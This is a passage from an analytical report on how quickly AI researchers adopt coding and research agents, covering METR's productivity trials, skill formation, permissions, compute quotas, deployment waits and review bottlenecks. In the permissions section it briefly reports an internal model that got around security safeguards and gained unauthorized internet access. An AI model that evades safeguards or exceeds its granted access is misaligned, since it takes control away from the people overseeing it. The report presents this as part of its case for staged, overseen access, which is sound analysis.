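| GPUs, counting from the study by Raina and colleagues | 2009 | 2013 | About 4 |
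| GPUs, counting from AlexNet | 2012 | 2013 | Less than 1 |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Unclear | Unclear |
| PyTorch | 2017 | Around the end of 2018 | About 2 |
| JAX | 2018 | Not reached across the field | None |

TensorFlow's rise is hard to date because the conference counts leave out Theano and Caffe. The estimated adoption time for PyTorch may be slightly too long, because researchers choose their tools months before their papers appear.

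The dates in the table come from a standard S-shaped curve for the spread of a new tool:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(t − T)

Here p is the share of people using the tool at time t, T is the date when half use it, and r sets how fast it spreads. Two yearly shares are enough to solve for r and T. For GPUs, the 2012 and 2013 figures put T about six months after AlexNet's win and imply that use rose from 10% to 90% in about 16 months. For PyTorch, the combined conference shares imply that the same rise would take about three and a half years.

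A curve with two unknowns always fits two points exactly, so later data test it better. The GPU curve predicts 99% for 2014, close to the actual 95%. The PyTorch curve predicts 88% for 2020, but Hogarth and Benaich found 75%, using a slightly different count. The last users to switch seem to have done so later than the curves predict.

GPUs took longer to catch on than PyTorch but spread faster once they did. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by such a large margin that entrants who kept their old methods had little chance of winning. PyTorch made daily work easier without making existing results obsolete, so a researcher in the middle of a project could reasonably wait until the next one to switch.

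### How far the comparison carries over to AI agents

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to practice inside frontier labs. Horace He's main counts exclude authors from Google and Facebook, two of the largest employers of AI researchers, and neither OpenAI nor DeepMind published all of its code. OpenAI's switch is more direct evidence, but its announcement gives only the date of the formal decision, and it is unknown when most of its researchers had switched.

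Adopting agents also changes a researcher's work more than switching frameworks does. A researcher who moves to PyTorch still writes the code, checks it and is responsible for the result. A researcher who gives an experiment to an agent has to decide what the agent may do and how much of its work to check, and may need colleagues to agree. In other respects agents are easier to adopt. They take instructions in plain English, can work on old code without anyone rewriting it first, and can do some of the rewriting when it is necessary.

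A two-year delay in adopting new AI models would set researchers back more than the same delay in adopting PyTorch did, because the models improve faster. PyTorch got better between 2017 and 2019 but remained much the same tool, while a researcher two years behind on AI models would be working with far weaker ones.

GPUs and PyTorch also both succeeded, and tools that failed leave less evidence. Chainer, a framework that the Japanese company Preferred Networks released in 2015, made step-by-step execution popular before PyTorch existed. In late 2019, the PyTorch project blog announced that Preferred Networks was itself moving fully to PyTorch (PyTorch, 2019). Researchers who had chosen Chainer got easy debugging up to two years early but then had to switch again. Step-by-step execution took more than three years from Chainer's release to reach half of the researchers in these counts.

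## Learning to work with AI tools

Working with an agent takes different skills from writing code. It is more like supervising a capable assistant who has never seen the project. A researcher has to decide which tasks to hand over, explain them, notice when an attempt is failing and, with practice, run several agents at once. Learning these skills takes time away from research.

### What a researcher has to learn

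Deciding whether to hand over a task means comparing times. Suppose a researcher could do a task alone in time T. Using an agent instead takes time s to write the instructions and c to check the result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected time is then s + c + (1 − p)·T, which is less than T only if

p > (s + c) / T

If a researcher spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the result, handing a two-hour task to an agent is worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. For a researcher who knows the code well enough to do the same task in 40 minutes, the agent must succeed more than 75% of the time. Beginners may badly misjudge how often the agent will succeed, and they also take longer to write instructions and check results.

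Writing clear instructions may be the quickest skill to learn. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote significantly better prompts after one 60-minute session with an AI tutor. But they practiced on self-contained exercises. In a real project, an agent often needs information that nobody has written down, such as why the team rejected an obvious approach.

Learning when to give up is harder. Each failure should lower the user's estimate of p, but a failed attempt can look close to working, which makes it tempting to ask for one more fix. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) concludes that developers need guidance to notice when they are not making progress. Experience seems to change this behavior. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20%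 of sessions. The share rises above 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, but they also interrupt the agent somewhat more often.

Running several agents at once adds a scheduling problem. If an agent works for r minutes and then needs a minutes of attention, one researcher can keep about (r + a)/a agents busy. With 20-minute runs and 5 minutes of attention, the researcher can keep about five agents busy. If the researcher needs another 3 minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, the number falls to three and a half.

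METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1 and 1.5. The time saved may overstate the benefit, because the extra tasks may have been less valuable. Parallel work may also make it harder to concentrate. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported switching between tasks more often with AI and reaching deep focus much less often.

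### How learning lowers output at first

If a researcher is 20% less productive with an agent than without one at first, improves at a steady rate, and breaks even after 50 hours, the loss over those 50 hours averages 10%, or five hours of work. If the improvement continues at the same rate, the gains make up for the loss after 100 hours, by which point the researcher is 20% more productive than without AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so 100 hours would take about five weeks.

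Real learning curves are unlikely to be this regular, and some may not dip at all. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of software projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Development sped up in the first two months, although the projects' code became more complex over time. The study measured the output of whole projects, so it doesn't show how long each person took to do a task.

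### METR's trial in early 2025

The best-known evidence that AI can slow people down comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, with models far weaker than today's. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 developers who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

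Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts were further off; economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

Because some tasks were harder than others, METR estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

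T is the time a task took, and AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast, made before random assignment, of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. A simple comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown, because slightly harder tasks were assigned by chance to the AI group.

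Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

Developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks where it was allowed, so having the option would not, on average, have slowed down someone who always knew when AI would save time. Some of the slowdown must therefore come from poor choices about when to use AI, unless developers preferred easier work to faster work or felt that the experiment obliged them to use it. Practice should in principle improve those choices, but these developers still believed at the end of the trial that AI had saved them time.

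Memory appears to be no more reliable over a longer period. In a METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the trial was under way. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

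### Whether inexperience explains the slowdown

Many readers of the trial blamed the result on the developers' inexperience with the tools. Almost all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but 56% had never used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison argued that AI tools are much harder to learn than most people expect, and noted that one of the developers who gained most from AI was among the most experienced with Cursor.

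METR checked this explanation in several ways:

- Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.
- Leaving out each developer's first tasks with AI, up to the first eight, made little difference.
- The slowdown did not shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use.
- Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, but this figure came from a single developer.

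After METR published the paper, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the estimated speedup after 50 hours of Cursor use to roughly zero. Even a clear speedup among experienced users would have been ambiguous, because heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful by comparison.

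A reply on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, also defended the trial, noting that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor at the end of it. The outside experts had also predicted large savings despite being told that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor before, so a steep learning curve would have surprised them too.

This doesn't rule out benefits that appear only after hundreds of hours. In the imaginary researcher's case, a trial that ended at 50 hours would miss the whole gain but would show the slowdown shrinking. METR saw no such trend, but with only 16 developers, its trial could easily have missed a gradual improvement.

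METR classed lack of skill with AI tools as a factor with an unclear effect. It found better evidence for five other factors: developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten project knowledge. Most of these make it less worthwhile to hand a task to AI under the earlier formula. Knowing a project well lowers T, and unreliable output lowers p. To the extent that these factors caused the slowdown, it was not an adoption lag, and more practice with the same tools would have done little to remove it.

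### The second study

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more recent tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
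|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it. Learning could explain the change, but the models had improved in the meantime, and the gain might have been smaller if the six people who didn't return had taken part. Both intervals for the second study also include zero, so its data are consistent with no effect.

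METR calls these estimates unreliable, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because a random draw would have barred them from using AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

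Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Both of METR's experiments measured tasks individually, so they could have missed much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer models as causing material acceleration. The data offer only weak support for this view. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected a substantial saving. No reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers held back. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that they found it useful, but it is poor evidence that AI made them faster,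 since 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed the group down.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, people with an older model needed about 1.8 times as much working time as those with a newer one to reach the same result.

### Evidence from longer periods of use

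Usage data cover far more people than experiments do. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points within the same kind of task and about 4 after also adjusting for model, type of use and country. Compared with newer users, they also more often worked through a task with Claude in several rounds instead of handing it over with a single instruction.

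These differences could come from practice, but Anthropic compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people as they learned. Early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results may have stopped using the tools. Even if practice explains the entire difference, 3 to 5 points is a modest gain for six months or more of practice.

Other studies follow the same developers over time. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, examined two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code but deleted much more too. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers and found a modest shift toward checking work over the study period. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked individual contributors to the public code of OpenAI's agent, Codex.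 It found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

Models improved during all three studies, so none of them isolates the effect of practice.

### Skill formation and loss

Using AI may also stop people from learning skills they will need later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a programming library they had never used. The half who could use an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an agent.

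Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant, as Anthropic reports in its summary of the study:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegated everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
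| Delegated more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts took no longer than those who delegated more and more, and they scored 30 points higher. Learning therefore doesn't always take extra time. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have already been stronger programmers.

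*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) found a similar pattern among 54 computer science students who built a simple web game. One group had an agent that edited their code directly, while the other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent wrote more accurate code but understood it much less well. Novices with the agent did as well on the initial task as more skilled students, so a research manager could struggle to tell from finished work who can check it.

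Both experiments tested people within hours, so they measure what people failed to learn in one session. Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of practitioners named declining skills as a challenge. Yet 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they built their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, and 15 of them did so by asking AI for explanations.

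*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage logs record how people use the skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones. A frontier lab that tracked only its output might therefore not notice that its junior researchers were learning less.

### Whether better models make learning easier

A better model makes some skills less important. It can work out what a vague instruction means and read the project's code for missing details, which reduces the time s spent on instructions. It also succeeds more often, so a beginner's poor judgment does less harm. Someone who hands over only tasks that last year's model could do may need little training.

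Researchers rarely stop there, because the largest savings come from longer tasks. Success is uncertain again on those tasks, and people have to relearn where the model fails. Breaking a problem into parts, describing what a good result looks like and spotting a suspicious one are skills that last longer, because they are useful with any model.

Managing many agents is a newer skill, and METR has tried rehearsing it. Kwa (2026) describes a game in which a manager and two researchers worked on their real priorities with imaginary future agents. Each turn represented half a day and took 15 minutes, with 5 for a planning meeting and 10 for writing down what each person and agent was doing each hour. Under the rules, the agents could write as well as an entry-level METR employee, but only if the players gave them the relevant context.

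Whether people can keep up depends on how quickly they learn relative to how quickly models change. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a researcher who learned in five weeks, as in the imaginary example, would have more than two months to benefit before the next doubling. One who needed six months would still be learning when a much stronger model arrived, and the amount of wasted effort would depend on how many of the skills carried over.

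## Tools, access and permissions for AI agents

A researcher who knows how to supervise agents still has to give them the tools and access they need. When a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

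The engineer could be brief because Claude could access the running jobs and test changes. In a lab that had not arranged this access, the same model would have been of little use, even to a skilled engineer.

### What an agent needs to diagnose a failed run

Suppose an agent has to find out why a training run stopped overnight. Each missing piece holds it up at a different point.

| What the lab has to supply | Where the agent gets stuck without it |
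|---|---|
| Written context, such as notes on the code and recent changes | It can't tell a faulty setting from a deliberate one |
| Logs and data | It knows that the run stopped but not what happened just before |
| An isolated environment (a private copy of the software) | It can't try a fix without putting other people's runs at risk |
| Permission to submit jobs to the cluster | It can suggest a cause but can't reproduce the crash |
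| Tests | It can't tell whether a fix repaired the run or only hid the error |
| Credentials and a sufficient spending limit | It stops at the first login, or runs out of computing time halfway through |

Because the agent needs all six pieces, a lab may see little benefit until its preparations are nearly complete. If each piece is in place for 90% of tasks, and the gaps are independent, the agent has everything it needs for 0.9^6, or about 53%, of tasks. Perfecting one piece raises this only to 59%. Real gaps probably overlap, since a team with good notes tends to have good tests too, which would make the share higher.

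*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a working version of this setup. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude write a program that predicts the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The sample request to the cluster's scheduler is for one GPU for 48 hours. Claude worked from a file of instructions, which it could edit, and recorded its progress in a second file. The second file also listed failed approaches so that later sessions would not try them again. Claude saved its work after each meaningful step so that little would be lost if the computing allocation ran out.

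Claude checked its results against those of an established program. For a while it tested only one set of parameter values, which let bugs through, and it spent hours on errors that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Within a few days, its results differed from the program's by less than 1%. Specialist groups had spent months to years on comparable software, although Claude's version was not accurate enough everywhere for production use.

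AI research often lacks a known correct result to check against. Nobody knows in advance how well a new training method should perform, so a disappointing result could mean a bad idea or a bug. An agent can confirm that a crashed run has restarted much more easily than it can confirm that the run is now correct.

### What OpenAI built around Codex

Some of the best evidence on the work of preparing an environment for AI agents comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started from an empty codebase in late August 2025 and built an internal software product, with Codex writing all the code. A harness, or scaffold, is the set of prompts, tools and control code around a model that lets it do a job.

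Three engineers, later seven, worked on the product for five months. Codex wrote about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 changes, an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. At 3.5 changes per engineer per day, 1,500 changes took about 430 engineer-days, so the estimate implies more than 4,000 engineer-days without Codex. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and the team started from nothing, so it had no earlier output to measure against.

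Progress was slower than expected at first, which Lopopolo blames on missing tools and structure rather than Codex's ability. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had it build the missing part. This preparation had become their main job, but Lopopolo gives no separate figure for the time it took. Output per engineer rose even as the team grew. The better environment is a likely reason, though improvements in the underlying model could have contributed.

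The team first put all its guidance for Codex into one large file, which took up context needed for the task and soon went out of date. It then cut the file to about 100 lines that listed where Codex could find more detailed documents. Automatic checks confirmed that these documents were current, and an agent regularly looked for outdated pages and proposed corrections. The engineers also had to write down decisions they had made in chat threads, because Codex could not otherwise access them.

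Codex could start a separate copy of the product for each change, with its own logs and performance data, which the system deleted afterwards. This let it reproduce a bug, try a fix and check the result without disturbing anyone. Engineers could set measurable goals, such as a start-up time under 800 milliseconds. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

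A research lab would find some of this harder to copy, because much of its code is older than its agents and its experiments can take days to produce results. Lopopolo warns against assuming that Codex would work as independently elsewhere without a similar investment. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, adds that a harness can capture only part of what experienced developers know.

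Codex wrote the product and its documents, tests and checks, but people still have to set a model's permissions because they must decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI's team let agents merge their own changes and made human review optional, reasoning that mistakes took little effort to correct while waiting lost a lot of time. Mistakes can do far more damage on a cluster that trains frontier models.

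### Why permissions take time

An agent that investigates a training run may need to work close to a lab's most valuable secrets, including unreleased methods and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model. Labs also have reason to worry about what agents do with their access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

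The lab's own systems may not be ready either. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a lab may have to do a lot of security work before it can safely give agents broad access.

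Agents could also do damage by accident. One routine upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of jobs, and an agent with permission to make such changes could do the same. A lab can limit this risk by granting permissions in stages. An agent might at first only read logs, then run small, isolated tests, and later submit larger jobs, with a person approving anything that affects other teams.

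Staged access takes time because staff need to watch an agent at one stage before they trust it with the next, and they may want to repeat the process for a new model. Each approval also interrupts the work. If Claude had needed permission for ten tests during its two-hour diagnosis, and each approval had taken 20 minutes, the job would have taken more than five hours.

### Compute quotas

Agents use scarce chips to run both the model and the experiments it starts, though the cost can look small. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, or about $10 a session. In an AI safety project at Anthropic, agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted, whereas two human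 researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

For a lab short of chips, the greater cost is the experiments it can't run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

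If a lab uses 10% of its experiment compute to run AI agents, progress falls by 4.6% unless research labor, whether by people or AI, increases. To break even, the agents have to raise total labor by about 9%, or by 76% if the lab diverts half of its experiment compute. A modest allocation is therefore easy to justify, but each further increase has to produce more labor to be worthwhile.

A quota on chip use can therefore make sense even in a lab that trusts its agents completely. Slow approvals are an adoption lag, since the lab can decide faster, but a quota set because chips are scarce reflects a bottleneck.

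### Deliberate waiting periods

Labs sometimes delay using a new model on purpose. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. After training a model more capable than any before it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

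The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, by preventing a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Amodei considers it dangerous for any company to let models create their successors without human intervention or understanding. Current models can't do this, but Amodei thinks they may be able to soon.

Such a limit would most naturally apply to internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research, point out that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Yet Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that US and EU rules in 2025 dealt mainly with systems for outside users, and that the rules' unclear scope could leave internal systems without the intended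 oversight. Amodei wants Congress to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Such a law could add a further delay at every lab, depending on how long the assessments took.

Two weeks is short compared with the pace of improvement. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a lab that was always 14 days behind its newest model would work with a horizon about 8% shorter. Amodei has proposed that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which would make the horizon 32 to 43% shorter. The actual loss varies over time, because capability rises with each new model rather than continuously. The loss would also be smaller if the lab spent the wait on security checks and permissions that it needed anyway.

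Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much such waits would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model gives these median delays:

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
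| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Both rows assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and the estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland's group expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues.

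Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait but wants a longer one. The Straits Times notes that 14 days is well short of Amodei's own recommendation, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has argued that even six weeks is a substantial delay when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Another weakness of the rule is that someone has to judge which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve future models. Diagnosing a failed training run for Claude's successor would presumably have to wait, but the same repair on shared software could help both capabilities and safety teams. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026) proposes a broader rule that would be easier to check. A lab would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then use that version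 only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find.

During a deployment lag, a lab can still put more compute into research with its older models. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, therefore compare a lag with a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They rate the cap as about as good as the lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run.

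*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public unless its developer also delays development and internal use. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release for at least four months, but its own researchers were already using a preview version, so the delay did not prevent faster research within the company.

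## Checking AI work and reorganizing research teams

An agent with the right access can produce code and results faster than its user can check them. As researchers delegate more of this work, they spend more of their day checking whether the results are right.

### Time saved after checking

If a researcher delegates a task and repairs whatever is wrong with the result, the saving is

time saved = T − (s + c + r)

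As before, T is the time needed to do the task by hand, s is the time to write instructions, and c is the time to check the result, and r is the time spent on repairs. The agent's running time doesn't count if the researcher can do something else meanwhile.

Suppose an experiment script takes four hours to write by hand. The table compares three agents that could write it instead.

| | Ordinary agent | Ten times faster | Easier to check |
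|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 20 min | 2 min | 20 min |
| Writing instructions | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Checking | 2 h | 2 h | 1 h |
| Repairs | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min | 30 min |
| Researcher's total time | 3 h 45 min | 3 h 45 min | 2 h |
| Time saved | 15 min | 15 min | 2 h |

The ordinary agent writes the script in a twelfth of the time a person would need but saves the researcher only 15 minutes, and making the agent ten times faster would not save the researcher any more time.

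Anthropic (2025) asked 1,250 professionals about working with AI. One of them, a mathematician quoted by Winsome Marketing, said that after verification the work "basically ends up being the same time". An information security researcher felt that having to confirm every detail defeated the purpose. Both were using models that are now a year old.

Checking also tends to be hardest where AI could help most. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says Claude can compile a broad overview of research in minutes, but its value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it.

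Researchers don't have to check everything. A check that takes time c is worth doing if

e·L > c

where e is the chance that it catches a mistake and L is the time the mistake would otherwise cost. If e is 5%, a mistake that would waste 20 hours of a team's time justifies an hour of checking. One that would spoil a chart and take 20 minutes to fix justifies only a minute.

### How trust grows

It makes sense to start with tasks that are quick to check and do little harm if they go wrong. In an August 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) found that they often gave Claude work that was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring, even as the number of actions Claude took between human inputs rose from about 10 to 20.

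Researchers learn more about how often an agent fails with each result they check. If they check n results of the same kind and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. That means below 10% after 30 results and below 1% after 300. The rule assumes that the checks would have found any errors and that the tasks are alike, so finding no errors in 30 plotting scripts is little help in judging whether the agent can design an experiment.

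By 2026, Anthropic's staff were delegating far more to Claude. In May, Claude wrote over 80% of the code they merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Anthropic reports that 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

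A Claude model judged those sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The judge might overlook the same mistakes as the agent. Users who stop checking also make fewer corrections, so growing trust could raise the success rate even if the agent did not improve. These effects seem unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

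Even with a 76% success rate, a researcher who can't tell which sessions failed has to check all of them. Checking is much easier when the outcome is measurable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. Anyone could confirm the improvement by counting errors, though the count wouldn't show whether a fix had broken something else.

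People can also delegate more work to AI than they can keep track of. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Someone in that position would have to relearn the project before they could check it.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as its staff began to produce more code. In response, it introduced an automated reviewer, a Claude model that checks each proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

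Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is valuable, but most would still have got through. People also have to spend time dismissing false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they occur. Research code may be harder to review than a website's, because a bug in an experiment may only make a number slightly wrong, while a serious bug on a website eventually causes a visible failure.

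Adding a second automated reviewer might help less than expected. If two reviewers each caught a third of the bugs independently, together they would catch 56%. If both used the same model and missed the same bugs, they would still catch only a third.

The shortage of human attention extends beyond code review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast agents would shorten those sessions by only a fifth.

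Waiting agents are not necessarily a problem, however. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Giving attention to the right agents matters more. One engineer compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger.

For engineering and research staff, a week of agent output would take 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute, which implies about 6.4 million words. Someone who read for 20 hours a week would get through less than 5% of it. Much of the output is presumably intermediate steps that nobody needs to see, but people still need a way to find the parts that matter.

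Anthropic's staff have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents or having one agent review another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions and was highest among infrastructure teams, at 29%.

### Review at other companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence from outside the frontier labs. The two Harvard economists studied 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing changes at companies that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. Assistants, unlike agents, only suggest code as a person types.

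| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

Chen and Stratton's data rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed work after companies adopted agents. They attribute the lack of a larger increase to review. After adoption, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. They found no sign that the average task had grown, which could also have explained why companies didn't complete many more tasks.

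The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would have developed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which had little to do with a company's growth. The measure of completed work relies on companies' task-tracking systems, so it could miss useful tools that nobody had listed as a task. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, but Jellyfish reviewed the paper only for confidential information.

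*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites usage data that a software vendor collected from more than 10,000 developers. Merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%, while measures of how much software the organizations delivered stayed flat. This evidence is weaker because it shows only that these changes happened together.

### What companies told Anthropic

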